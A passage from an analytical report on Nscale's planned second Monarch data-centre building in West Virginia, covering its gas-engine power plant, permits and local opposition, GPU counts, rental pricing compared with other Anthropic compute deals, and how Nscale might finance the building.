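Nscale plans three buildings in the first phase. It originally put their combined capacity at 1.35 gigawatts, but its updated web page for the campus lists 1.38 gigawatts, exactly three times the 460 megawatts that the October reports gave for Building 2. This supports the reported figure, and the three buildings are probably the same size. By a Bloomberg estimate that Stanciuc cites, 460 megawatts is about what 345,000 American homes draw at any one time.

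Nscale also advertises room for more than 8 gigawatts, which EdgeIR dates to 2031. Nscale (2026) applied the figure to on-site power when it announced the purchase, while SiliconANGLE applied it to computing. The first phase needs 2.16 gigawatts of generators for 1.38 gigawatts of computing. At that ratio, 8 gigawatts of generators would support about 5.1 gigawatts of computing. Either way, the later phases are an ambition, and Building 2 doesn't depend on them.

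It is unclear whether Nscale has started on Building 2 itself. In September the site manager, Jason Bechtle, told Jenkins (2026, *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon*) that crews were still doing civil work, such as levelling the ground, and would soon start putting up buildings. Contractors often prepare the ground for several buildings at once, so Nscale may have done some of this work for Building 2. But it has a signed customer only for Building 1, so it has good reason to put that one up first.

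Nscale's earlier plans suggest that Building 2 could open in the first half of 2028, if Building 1 opens in late 2027 and those plans still hold. An older version of Nscale's web page set a target of early 2028 for the whole first phase, but the newer version of that passage has no date. In March, Nscale expected the first 2 gigawatts of power in the first half of 2028, according to The Energy Mag. On that schedule, Nscale would have less than two years to build two of its largest computing clusters to date on a bare site.

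### From the gas field to the building

Monarch's gas is to come from the Marcellus Shale, a rock formation under West Virginia and several neighbouring states. AIPCorp plans to deliver it through several pipelines, including the 30-mile Prosperity Line, which doesn't need the federal certificate required for interstate pipelines because it stays within West Virginia. In June the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection was still reviewing a construction permit for the pipelines to the site, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026).

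The gas is to run hundreds of on-site engines, each driving a generator. EnergyTech's *NScale Acquires 8-GW Monarch Compute Campus Project in West Virginia* reports that AIPCorp had already contracted Caterpillar and its regional distributor, Boyd CAT, to deliver 2 gigawatts of these machines. The regulator's review counts 864 gas engines, according to *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers* (Meadows, 2026). Together they would supply 2.16 gigawatts, or 2.5 megawatts each. Nscale's permit application lists 984 gas and diesel engines, so the other 120 are probably emergency diesel engines.

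With hundreds of small engines instead of a few large turbines, Nscale can start them in batches as it fills each building, and it loses only 2.5 megawatts when one breaks down. The drawback is that it has to install, connect and maintain 864 of them.

The table divides the plant equally among the three buildings. Nscale may not divide it that way.

| | First phase | One building's share |
|---|---|---|
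| Computing capacity | 1.38 gigawatts | 460 megawatts |
| Generating capacity | 2.16 gigawatts | 720 megawatts |
| Gas engines | 864 | 288 |

The gap between 460 and 720 megawatts suggests that 460 megawatts covers only the computers. The other 260 would have to power the cooling and provide spare capacity. If cooling and electrical losses add a quarter to the computers' demand, the building would need 575 megawatts, or 230 engines, leaving 58 in reserve for repairs and breakdowns. Monarch would need more spares than a data centre on the public grid because it would have no other power stations to make up for a failure.

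Nscale also needs batteries, which EnergyTech includes in the plan. During a training run, thousands of GPUs start and stop calculating at almost the same moment, so power demand can jump or drop in a fraction of a second, faster than an engine can speed up or slow down. The batteries can supply the difference or absorb the surplus until the engines catch up.

Cleanview lists no public plan to connect Monarch to the grid. This spares Nscale the kind of wait that ruined its British project with Microsoft, but it also means Nscale can't open Building 2 on grid power if the engines are late. By contrast, Starwood Digital Ventures plans to run Project Tamarack, a $12 billion campus also in Mason County, on grid power, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *$12B Data Center Coming to Mason County, WV* (2026).

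AIPCorp argued that on-site power would protect other customers from higher electricity bills. This is mostly right about the grid, since Monarch would not use the grid's power stations or need new lines. But Monarch would burn a lot of gas, and if that raised the regional price, gas-fired power stations and households with gas heating would pay more.

### State law and permits

West Virginia passed House Bill 2014 in 2025 to attract projects like this one. The law created a state programme to certify microgrid districts. A microgrid is a small power system that can run separately from the public grid. Monarch was the first campus to win certification, according to CommercialSearch's *Nscale to Buy AIPCorp, Take Over 8 GW Megaproject*. The law also stops counties and towns from applying their own zoning and noise rules to certified projects, so Mason County has little power to block or reshape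 the campus.

Certification does not replace environmental permits. Nscale applied on 20 April for a construction permit for the first phase. The regulator's review found that the plant could meet the air-quality requirements, but on 1 December Meadows still described the review as preliminary and the plant as proposed. That finding makes approval likely, but the regulator could still attach conditions that limit how many engines run or require more equipment to clean the exhaust.

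The April application covers all three buildings, so Building 2 should not need its own air permit unless Nscale changes the design. But a delay to the permit would hold up both buildings.

### Arguments in Mason County

The main argument for Monarch is money for public services. The state treasurer's office estimates that Monarch and Tamarack could together bring the local school system about $90 million a year, more than $3,300 for every county resident. Meadows, who supports the project, points out that the superintendent in Kanawha County, elsewhere in the state, has just proposed closing six elementary schools as enrolment falls and budgets tighten. The treasurer's estimate leaves out later phases, so it could be too low. But it depends on two campuses that have not opened, and Tamarack received its state certification only in September.

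Nscale was still hiring in September, and officials present the jobs as a lasting benefit. Most of the jobs will probably be in construction, since building a data centre takes far more people than operating one. Keeping the engines running should add some permanent jobs that a campus on the grid would not have.

Many residents doubt that the benefits will stay in the county. *Data center construction continues despite local pushback* (Johnson, 2026) connects their worries to West Virginia's long history with companies that extracted its resources. *As Data Centers Eye W.Va., Local Communities Feel Overlooked* (Schulz, 2026) reports a similar feeling that state officials were courting developers without listening to nearby communities. The school money addresses the complaint about benefits but not the lack of local control, because the state took most decisions away from local governments.

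Air pollution is the most serious dispute. On 19 November, West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Sierra Club Lists Mason County Data Center As Potential Top Polluter* (2026) reported that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had identified Monarch as a likely major source of pollution. The state's own review supports part of this, finding that the plant could emit about 619 short tons of hazardous air pollutants a year, including about 299 of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Federal rules classify a plant as a major source if it can emit 10 tons a year of any one such pollutant, so Monarch's potential formaldehyde emissions are about 30 times the threshold.

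Nick Preservati, director of the West Virginia Office of Energy, replied that these maximums are similar to, and sometimes lower than, those of existing power plants. Meadows added that they are only potential emissions and that actual data would be a fairer way to rank Monarch. Both points have some merit, but a data centre runs day and night, so its emissions could come closer to the maximum than those of a power station that runs mainly when demand is high. If a fifth of the engines were always in reserve, as in the example above, the total might fall by about a fifth. Preservati's comparison also doesn't settle how Monarch's formaldehyde emissions would compare, since gas engines typically emit more formaldehyde than turbines or coal plants of the same size.

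Opponents also fear more asthma and other breathing problems. Preservati answered that West Virginians also suffer from obesity, heart disease, diabetes and drug overdoses, and that better jobs improve health. Better jobs may improve health across the state, but that doesn't help people near the engines if their air gets worse. Meadows supports the campus but wants the state to explain how it will check emissions and enforce the limits.

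In July the regulator found that heavy runoff had overwhelmed the construction site's stormwater and erosion controls and contributed to flooding and sediment in a neighbouring residential area (Schulz, 2026, *Data Center Development Faces State Intervention For Failing To Prevent Flooding*). Nscale has pledged not to cool the computers with drinking water (Sævold, 2026, *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd*). The regulator's intervention was more relevant to the flooding, because keeping that pledge would protect the local water supply but not help neighbours whose homes flood when it rains.

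Noise may become a bigger issue once the engines start. A large gas engine is loud unless the operator encloses it and fits silencers, and more than 200 would power each building around the clock. The county can't use a noise ordinance against the engines. It is unclear what noise limit, if any, Nscale has agreed to.

The campus also includes a former state tree nursery with a small grove of American chestnuts, a species that a fungal blight nearly wiped out. *The Chestnut Grove Caught in the Middle* (Cole, 2026) describes how the grove became a focus of opposition to the data centre. Social media posts in October warned that bulldozers would destroy it after 1 November. Nscale replied that it had never planned to cut the trees down, and the governor's office announced that they would be moved in late 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Plans to Move Chestnut Grove* (2026). A forest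 pathologist warned that the move would kill the trees within two to five years. Building 1 is due to open at about the time of the move, so the trees are probably not in its way, but they could be in the way of a later building.

### Nscale's delivery record

Nscale has not yet run anything close to the size of one Monarch building. At the end of August it had about 55 megawatts of active capacity across five sites, ServerNews reports. Building 2 alone would have more than eight times that capacity.

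By the November prospectus, the company had seven active sites and about 50,000 GPUs, twice as many GPUs as two and a half months earlier. It did not disclose its new active capacity in megawatts. If the added GPUs drew as much power as the old ones, active capacity rose to about 110 megawatts, and Building 2 would still be more than four times as large.

On the same assumption, Nscale added about 22 megawatts a month. At that rate, adding 460 megawatts would take about 21 months, and filling both buildings would take about three and a half years. Work at Monarch could go much faster, because crews can repeat the same work in one large building. It could also be slower at first, because preparation for the two data centres that just opened began long before August, and Monarch also needs a new power plant.

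Nscale has already postponed the opening of its data centre at Loughton, England, from the last quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027, according to a passage from The Times that Wikiwand reproduces. The Times considered the delay slight. But Nscale had planned Loughton for Microsoft, so it is probably the British project that Microsoft left in October over the power connection. If so, the delay has grown from a few months to several years.

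Nidhi Chappell, who runs Nscale's AI infrastructure, previously held the same role at Microsoft, and told The Information that Nscale had "the experience and the recipe to scale". The company also inherited three years of work by Fidelis at the site. That experience makes large mistakes less likely, but it belongs to individuals and to the site's former developer, and Nscale itself has yet to show that it can build and run a data centre of this size. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* presents the unbuilt sites as a weakness in Nscale's case to investors, despite the company's fast growth.

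### What could delay Building 2

The first delay to Building 2 may come before construction, because Nscale needs a signed customer and a loan for it. Without either, Nscale could begin some groundwork but is unlikely to order most of the equipment.

After that, the power plant is the most likely cause of delay, because any shortage of engines would affect Building 2 more than Building 1. Suppose Nscale starts bringing engines into service on 1 October 2027, adds them at a steady pace until all 864 are in service at the end of June 2028, and gives the first 288 to Building 1. These dates are invented but fit Nscale's March plan.

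| Pace | Building 1 has full power | Building 2 has full power |
|---|---|---|
| 96 engines a month | End of December 2027 | End of March 2028 |
| 48 engines a month | End of March 2028 | End of September 2028 |

At half the planned pace, Building 1 is three months late and Building 2 is six months late. Nscale could reduce Building 2's delay by ordering engines early and storing them, but it would have to pay for them sooner.

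Permit problems are less likely but would do more damage. Without the air permit, Nscale probably can't install the engines, and opponents could appeal even after the regulator approves it. The pipelines pose a similar risk, because the engines can't run without gas and a dispute over a short stretch of land can delay a whole line.

Labour could also run short. Nscale would be building two data centres and a power plant at once in a county of 27,000 people, while Starwood builds Tamarack nearby. Both companies would need many of the same electricians and pipefitters. If there were too few, Nscale would probably assign those it had to Building 1, where Anthropic may already have the right to cancel over missed deadlines.

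## What 460 megawatts and $45 billion would buy

For $45 billion, Anthropic would probably get between 125,000 and 175,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs for the life of the contract. If the contract lasts six years, like the one for Building 1, each GPU would cost about $5 to $7 an hour. Both figures are estimates based on the building's power and the total price.

### The Vera Rubin rack

Each Vera Rubin NVL72 system planned for Monarch is a single rack, or cabinet, of computers. According to Nvidia, a rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that prepare data and direct the GPUs' work. It also contains network cards and the switches that connect the GPUs to each other.

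Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the rack's 72 GPUs have 20.7 terabytes in total. The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so engineers spread them over many, which must constantly exchange results. Each GPU can exchange about 3 terabytes a second with others in the rack, but its share of the connection to other racks is only 0.45 terabytes a second. That difference is a large part of why the 72 GPUs are sold as one machine.

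Nvidia says Vera Rubin can train a model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell, the previous generation, and answer users' questions at a tenth of the cost per token (a short piece of text). Nvidia chose the models and settings for both comparisons, and the training figure is a projection, so Anthropic's savings could be much smaller.

Liquid cools the rack and can enter it at 45°C. Hashrate Index notes that most sites can therefore do without chillers, the large refrigeration machines that use much of the electricity that goes to cooling in older data centres. A rack weighs about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes).

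Nvidia is increasing production of the systems Nscale would use, and Taiwanese server makers are already shipping them. If Building 2 opens in the first half of 2028, its racks should have fewer early faults than the first ones sold, but the design would already be more than a year old when the contract started.

### How many GPUs would fit

The number of GPUs depends mainly on how much power each rack needs:

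GPUs in the building = power available to the computers ÷ power per rack × GPUs per rack

With 200 kilowatts per rack, a round number for illustration, 460 megawatts would run 2,300 racks, or 165,600 GPUs.

Nvidia does not publish how much power a rack uses, according to Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs. Many websites repeat the same estimates, 190 kilowatts in a power-saving mode and 230 at full power, but Spheron traces them to one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives a maximum of 240 kilowatts. It is a better source because GIGABYTE sells the racks and its customers have to plan their power supply around its figures.

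The count also depends on whether the 460 megawatts include cooling. Nvidia gives Vera Rubin a power usage effectiveness of 1.1, so a site needs 1.1 megawatts in total for every megawatt its computers use. If the 460 megawatts had to power the whole site, about 418 would be left for the computers.

| Power per rack | GPUs if 460 megawatts is for computers only | GPUs if it includes cooling |
|---|---|---|
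| 190 kilowatts (Kuo, power-saving) | 174,300 | 158,500 |
| 200 kilowatts (illustration) | 165,600 | 150,500 |
| 230 kilowatts (Kuo, full power) | 144,000 | 130,900 |
| 240 kilowatts (GIGABYTE's maximum) | 138,000 | 125,500 |

The computers-only column is more likely to be right, given the size of Monarch's power plant. In March Nscale also described the 1.35 gigawatts then planned for the campus as "AI compute capacity".

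These counts assume that GPU racks use all the power available for computing. Separate racks for storage and networking would need some of it, and if they took 5%, the number of GPUs would fall from 138,000 to about 131,000.

Nvidia's planning figure is higher, at 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts, or 184,000 in 460 megawatts. It depends on MaxLPS, which Nvidia describes as a set of technologies for getting more computing from a fixed power supply. Operators normally reserve enough power for every GPU to run at its maximum. MaxLPS lets them manage the GPUs' power use and install more GPUs on the same supply. Nvidia projects a gain of up to 40% for Vera Rubin. Without that gain, the 184,000 figure would drop to about 131,000, close to the estimate from GIGABYTE's maximum.

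Nscale could use MaxLPS, since it is building Monarch to an Nvidia reference design from the same product family. But a GPU that runs on less power usually does less work, so Anthropic would get more GPUs for its money but not 40% more computing.

Nscale's contract figures offer a separate check. The company had nearly 289,000 GPUs running or under contract before the August deal. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports 461,000 in the September prospectus, an increase of 172,000. Anthropic's share of that increase is not public, but its 460 megawatts made up about 85% of the growth in Nscale's capacity over the same period, from 831 megawatts to 1.37 gigawatts, and its contracts made up about 85% of the growth in contract value. If Anthropic also accounts for 85% of the added GPUs, Building 1 will have about 146,000, which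 works out to 227 kilowatts per rack.

Some of the increase may be for Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, which agreed to rent up to 100,000 GPUs from Nscale a day before the Anthropic deal. If Nscale had counted all 100,000, only 72,000 would be left for Anthropic, and those would use barely half of the building's power. Nscale probably counted only a smaller, firm part of Figure's order.

The calculations below use 138,000 GPUs, the cautious end of the computers-only range. With that many, Building 2 would hold about 1,900 racks. Supermicro, another server maker, groups Vera Rubin racks into units of 1,152 GPUs, and the building would need about 120 of those units. It would have five times as many GPUs as the 27,500 planned for the national AI system that Nvidia is helping to build in Japan.

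### The price per megawatt and per GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. Its price is the yearly rent divided by the number of GPUs and then by the 8,760 hours in a year. The table shows the price under a six-year and a five-year contract because the length of the second deal is unknown.

| | Six years | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per year | $7.5 billion | $9 billion |
| Per megawatt-year | $16.3 million | $19.6 million |
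| Per GPU-hour, 200-kilowatt racks | $5.17 | $6.20 |
| Per GPU-hour, 240-kilowatt racks | $6.20 | $7.45 |
| Per GPU-hour, 240-kilowatt racks, cooling included in the 460 megawatts | $6.82 | $8.19 |

The price per megawatt-year is more certain than the price per GPU-hour because it does not require a guess about the racks. The price per GPU-hour is closer to what Anthropic would be buying, but it rises by 20% if each rack needs 240 kilowatts instead of 200, and by another 20% if the contract is a year shorter.

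If Anthropic paid less than $45 billion because Nscale delivered less, the hourly price would not necessarily be lower, since Anthropic would also get fewer GPU-hours.

Idle time would raise the effective price if this contract is also take-or-pay. If Anthropic used the GPUs 80% of the time, each hour of use would cost $7.76 instead of $6.20.

### Other contracts on the same measure

Anthropic's deal with Lambda, another neocloud, is the closest comparison. Outlook Business, citing Reuters, puts it at $35 billion for about 350 megawatts in Nueces County, Texas. The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) says no term was disclosed, while Enterprise DNA (2026) attributes a six-year term to Bloomberg. The Nscale contracts were larger, so Enterprise DNA is wrong to call the Lambda deal Anthropic's largest reported computing contract.

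Six years is still the best estimate of the Lambda deal's term. Peterson (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analysis for the investment research firm 22V Research, puts both the Lambda deal and the August Nscale deal at about $16 million per megawatt-year for Vera Rubin. The Lambda deal works out to $16.7 million per megawatt-year over six years, or $20 million over five. Peterson may have relied on the same Bloomberg report, though, so his figure is only modest support for a six-year term.

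SpaceX rents Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Channel Insider. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal* puts the total at $45 billion, which implies a three-year term at that rate. It lists the data centre's size as 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia processors.

The table uses 240-kilowatt racks for the three Vera Rubin deals and the reported number of processors for Colossus 1. The last row combines the value and capacity of all of Nscale's contracts at the end of August with their average term of 5.7 years, as reported by The Energy Mag.

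| Contract | Rent per year | Capacity | Per megawatt-year | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch Building 2, if six years | $7.5 billion | 460 megawatts | $16.3 million | $6.20 |
| Monarch Building 1 | $7.4 billion | 460 megawatts | $16.2 million | $6.15 |
| Lambda, if six years | $5.8 billion | 350 megawatts | $16.7 million | $6.34 |
| SpaceX Colossus 1 | $15 billion | 300 megawatts | $50 million | $7.78 |
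| All Nscale contracts | $18.1 billion | 1,370 megawatts | $13.2 million | Not calculated |

The reported price for Building 2 looks ordinary for Vera Rubin capacity, within 3% of the price in each of the other two such deals. But Anthropic is the customer in all three, so they don't show what anyone else would pay.

Colossus 1 costs about three times as much per megawatt as Monarch but only 25% more per GPU-hour, because each megawatt runs many more processors. Each processor uses under 1.4 kilowatts of site capacity, compared with more than 3 for a Rubin GPU in a 240-kilowatt rack, which suggests that Colossus 1's are an older type. Anthropic may have accepted the higher hourly price because the machines were already installed, whereas it has to wait until at least late 2027 for Monarch. The Colossus 1 contract is also half as long, so SpaceX has less time to recover its costs.

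Older chips usually rent for less when the customer isn't paying for speed. In October 2025, Nscale agreed to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GPUs for up to $24 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025). The price for these Blackwell-generation chips comes to $2.28 per GPU-hour over six years or $2.74 over five, less than half of the estimate for Building 2. But if training on Vera Rubin needs only a quarter as many GPUs, Anthropic would pay at least 30% less than Microsoft for the same work. The saving could be smaller, because Nvidia compared Vera Rubin with an earlier version of Blackwell than the one Microsoft ordered.

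The Microsoft contracts help explain why Nscale's average price is lower than Anthropic's. Nscale's contracts with other customers come to about $10.7 billion a year for 910 megawatts, or $11.8 million per megawatt-year. Anthropic would pay nearly 40% more per megawatt-year for Building 2.

Contracts also differ in what the rent includes. A customer can rent an empty building with power, or working computers with the networking, storage, software and engineers to run them. Microsoft's plan for Monarch combined a computing service lasting several years with a long lease on the data centre, so its price would have been hard to compare with Anthropic's even if the companies had published it. In the Lambda deal, Nvidia holds a 15-year lease on the building and buys the chips, according to Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Signs USD 35 Bn Computing Deal with Nvidia* (2026), and Lambda installs them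 and provides the service. Lambda therefore needs to borrow much less than Nscale, but how much it pays Nvidia in return is not public.

Cancellation rights affect the price because a supplier must recover its costs from guaranteed rent. Suppose equipment costs $600 million. If the customer commits to six years, the supplier needs $100 million a year to cover that, before interest. If the customer can leave freely after four years, a cautious supplier would ask for $150 million a year. Anthropic's known rights at Monarch should raise the price by less than this, since they depend on failures that Nscale can partly prevent. The cancellation terms of the Lambda deal are not public, so the small difference in price could reflect those terms, the site or rounding in the reported figures.

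### How little of the rent is electricity

At $7.5 billion a year, Anthropic would pay about $1.86 for each kilowatt-hour of computing capacity. If electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a little more than large American industrial customers usually pay, the extra 10% for cooling raises that to 11 cents, or about 6% of the rent. Electricity for the whole building would cost about $440 million a year.

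Peterson estimates that Anthropic could rent a "powered shell", a building with a power supply but no computers, for about $2 million per megawatt-year, or 12% of the price of Building 2. An actual lease may cost more. In July, Hut 8, the bitcoin miner developing Lambda's site, announced a 15-year lease worth $19.6 billion, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal*. If that lease covers only the 350 megawatts that Anthropic will use, it costs $3.7 million per megawatt-year.

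Electricity and the building would then make up 18% to 29% of Anthropic's rent. The rest would pay for chips and other equipment, staff, and Nscale's interest payments and profit. Chips are probably the largest part, since they account for about two thirds of the projected cost of the whole campus.

Late power is therefore a much bigger problem for Nscale than expensive power. If electricity cost twice as much as assumed, Nscale would pay an extra $440 million a year, while a month's delay to the engines could hold up $625 million of rent.

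## How Nscale would pay for the building

Nscale would probably need $20 billion to $30 billion to build and equip Building 2, in addition to the money for Building 1, which it had not secured when it filed its prospectus in September.

### What one building costs

Press reports put the cost of the three-building campus at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. Nscale's web page for Monarch gives a similar figure of more than $69 billion. An older version of the page gave more than $20 billion for a campus only 2% smaller. That figure probably left out the chips, since the campus would cost about $24 billion without them.

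It is unclear whether these totals include the power plant. The Information gives a figure for the project that excludes the electricity supply. At a rough assumption of $1.5 million per megawatt to buy and install gas engines, the 2.16 gigawatts planned for the first phase would add about $3.2 billion, or less than 5%.

The $30 billion that Nscale still needs for Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Dina says it is for the campus where Nscale is to serve Anthropic, while Eastmoney says it is for a single data centre. If Eastmoney is right, Building 1 costs much more than an equal third of the $71 billion ($23.7 billion).

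The most likely reason is that Building 1 comes first, so its budget has to cover shared infrastructure such as pipelines, roads and parts of the power plant. Its chips would cost about $15.7 billion, a third of the $47 billion. The other $14.3 billion of its cost would then be about 60% of the campus's non-chip costs, and Buildings 2 and 3 would cost about $20.5 billion each.

But the $30 billion may also include items that construction budgets often leave out, such as interest during construction and cash that lenders want Nscale to hold in reserve. Building 2 would need these too, so it could cost nearly as much as Building 1.

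A Monarch building would be expensive for its size at either $23.7 billion or $30 billion, which work out to $51 million and $65 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) estimates that a Portuguese data centre with Nscale's chips will have cost $8.8 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt, when it reaches 233 megawatts in 2027. Part of the difference is that the Portuguese site uses an older type of chip. Monarch also needs its own power plant, which would account for some of the difference if the totals include it.

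The table compares three possible costs of Building 2 with $45 billion of rent over six years. The last two columns apply if Nscale borrows the whole cost at 10% interest and repays it in equal yearly amounts during the contract.

| Cost of Building 2 | Rent minus cost, over six years | Loan payments per year | Rent left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.5 billion | $24.5 billion | $4.7 billion | $2.8 billion |
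| $23.7 billion | $21.3 billion | $5.4 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $30 billion | $15 billion | $6.9 billion | $0.6 billion |

The rent comfortably exceeds the building's cost in every row, but interest takes up much of the difference, and Nscale also has to pay to run the building. The illustrative figures Nscale gave investors, $18.1 billion of yearly revenue and $13.6 billion of adjusted profit, imply that running costs take about a quarter of revenue. For Building 2, that would be $1.9 billion a year. Nscale would then have about $900 million a year left in the cheapest case and $200 million in the middle one, but would be $1.3 billion a year short if the building cost $30 billion.

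This probably overstates running costs. Nscale shares some of its other sites with their owners and presumably pays them rent, whereas it owns Monarch. It would also still have the building and the engines after six years, so it could repay the debt on them more slowly. Even so, at $30 billion the deal would make money only if borrowing were cheap or the building kept earning well after Anthropic's contract ended.

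### What Nscale has

Nscale cannot pay for much of this from its own business. In the first half of 2026 it lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million. Rijo lists $189.6 million of direct costs for providing the service and $51.3 million for product and technology. Those costs exceeded revenue by about $100 million, so some $920 million of the loss came from other items. Some of these may have been charges that used no cash, such as share awards to staff or changes in the recorded value of securities, so the loss is a poor guide to how fast Nscale is spending money.

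Nscale's revenue is growing quickly. In November the company gave preliminary figures of $307.5 million in revenue and a $1.69 billion loss for the first nine months of the year, according to Dina. About $167 million of that revenue came in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, as did about $670 million of the loss. At the third-quarter rate, Nscale would need about 11 years of revenue to match what Anthropic would pay for Building 2 in one year.

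Nscale's debt has grown even faster, from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $137.4 million at the end of June and $5.5 billion at the end of September. Nscale may have arranged some of this borrowing before the summer, because it takes some of its loans in instalments, and they usually count as debt only once it has drawn the money.

The table lists the main funding that Nscale has announced or disclosed since early 2026. The entries for the Norwegian loan and the credit line come from a list by Todorova, who wrote about Nscale's risks for Leverage Shares, which sells investment products.

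| Funding | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of new shares in March | $2 billion | General expansion |
| Loan secured on GPUs | $1.4 billion | Clusters in Europe |
| Norwegian loan | $790 million | Norway |
| Credit line signed in July | $900 million | Not specified |
| Two loans completed in August | About $3 billion | Sites in Texas and North Carolina |
| Convertible financing in September | $3.36 billion | Not specified |

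These sums come to about $11.5 billion, but some $5.2 billion of that is for other sites. Even if Nscale had spent none of the remaining $6.3 billion and put it all into Building 1, it would cover about a fifth of the $30 billion needed. Nscale is also working on 11 data-centre projects besides Monarch, according to Deutscher, and some of them will need the same money.

Nscale previously said its financial resources would last at least 12 months, but in November it said it would need additional financing in 2027, Eastmoney reports. Dobler (2026), in *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung*, found the same warning in the amended prospectus. Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the share sale is complete. This saves little compared with the cost of a building, but it suggests that management is worried about everyday spending as well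 as construction.

### Turning a contract into loans

Nscale would borrow the $20 billion against Anthropic's promise to pay rent, which is how it has borrowed for other sites. Its own accounts are too weak for lenders to give it that much without such a promise.

As in Texas, the borrower would be a separate company. Nscale would transfer the Anthropic contract and the right to buy the chips to it, and all of this would be collateral for the loan. If the company stopped paying, the lender could take control of it, keep the building running and collect the rent.

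The lender then looks for reasons Anthropic might not pay its rent. Its lawyers study when Anthropic can cancel, and its engineers check the building schedule and the power supply. It also wants evidence that Nvidia will deliver the chips on time. Anthropic's credit matters most, because the building earns nothing if the tenant cannot pay. Anthropic's payment conditions make the risk harder to assess, since its rent depends on working computers that Nscale has yet to deliver.

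Next comes the size of the loan. Lenders usually want the expected cash to exceed the loan payments by a safety margin:

Largest yearly loan payment = (yearly rent − yearly running costs) ÷ required cover

Building 2 would bring in $7.5 billion a year in rent and cost $1.9 billion a year to run, leaving $5.6 billion. If the lender required $1.30 of cash for every $1 of loan payments, Nscale could afford payments of about $4.3 billion a year. Over six years, that would support a loan of about $19 billion at 10% interest, or about $21 billion at 7%. The $1.30 requirement and the interest rates are assumptions, since Nscale has not published loan terms for Monarch.

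A $19 billion loan would leave Nscale to raise about $2 billion if the building cost $20.5 billion, $5 billion if it cost $23.7 billion and $11 billion if it cost $30 billion. Lenders normally want the owner to put in this money early. Raising it is the hardest part for Nscale, because it has to come from shareholders or from borrowing by the parent company.

Nscale could borrow more by financing the building separately from the chips. Lenders want a chip loan repaid by the end of the contract, because six-year-old chips may be worth little. A building and its power plant can last for decades, so a loan for them can run longer and have lower yearly payments. But a lender on a 15-year loan could rely on only six years of rent from Anthropic, and would have to believe that Nscale could find another tenant in rural West Virginia.

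The lender releases the loan in stages as Nscale meets agreed conditions, such as taking delivery of a batch of chips. When the rent starts, it typically goes into an account that the lender controls. Running costs come out first, then loan payments and any required reserve, and Nscale receives what is left.

Nscale has already raised money in a similar way. In August, Nscale (2026) announced two loans, the one for the Texas campus and another of up to $1.2 billion for a site in Madison, North Carolina. Both are mainly for GPUs and the equipment around them, and both received investment-grade ratings, which means a rating agency considers the risk of default fairly low. Nscale's own finances can hardly account for those ratings, so they probably depend on its customers and the collateral for the loans.

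The loans are good evidence that Nscale can borrow against contracts, but they total only about a tenth of what it needs for Building 1. A $19 billion loan would probably require many lenders, and each would have to accept a large exposure to Anthropic.

A guarantee from a financially stronger company, like the one Nvidia was discussing for Building 1 in October, would help Nscale borrow. If Nvidia agreed to pay whenever Nscale's site company could not, lenders could rely on Nvidia's credit for the guaranteed part of the debt. They might then ask for less interest and a smaller safety margin. No comparable talks have been reported for Building 2.

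### The convertible financing

The convertible financing that Nscale agreed in September could cover part of what lenders won't provide. 杨 puts the total at $3.36 billion and says the American investment firm Third Point led the investment. Nvidia, Apollo, Citadel, Hudson Bay Capital and an Abu Dhabi state investor also took part. Deutscher, working from the first prospectus, gives $3.1 billion of convertible notes, so some investors may have joined later or on different terms.

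Convertible notes often turn into shares at a discount to the price other investors pay when the company lists. At a 20% discount, an investor who lent $100 million would get shares at $8 if they were sold to the public at $10, and would receive 12.5 million shares worth $125 million. If the company never lists, the investor still has a claim to repayment. The discount and interest rate on Nscale's notes are not public.

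If the debt converts into shares, Nscale will never have to repay it. If all $3.36 billion was on Nscale's books by 30 September, it made up about 60% of the company's $5.5 billion of debt. Conversion would then cut the total to about $2.1 billion and make it easier for Nscale to borrow again, but existing shareholders would own less of the company. Without any discount, $3.36 billion would convert into about 11% of the company if it were worth $30 billion, or 21% if it were worth $16 billion.

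Nscale's September filing disclosed $1 billion from Nvidia, and its November filing showed that Nvidia had committed $2 billion, Dina reports. The later figure probably reflects fuller disclosure of the original plan, though Nvidia could have first agreed to $1 billion and added the rest later. In early September, while the deal was still under negotiation, The Next Web reported that about $2 billion would come from Nvidia and $1.5 billion from notes led by Third Point. Deutscher also describes Nvidia's share in the first filing as "at least" $1 billion.

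On either reading, Nvidia provided about 60% of the round and the other investors put in about $1.4 billion in total, so Nscale raised much less than the headline figure from investors that don't sell chips.

### Nvidia as its customer's investor

Critics of such deals object that Nvidia is funding buyers of its chips. When Nscale spends the $2 billion on Nvidia systems, Nvidia records the purchase as revenue, and investors may take the sale as evidence of demand even though Nvidia partly paid for it. If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia would lose sales and the value of its investments at the same time.

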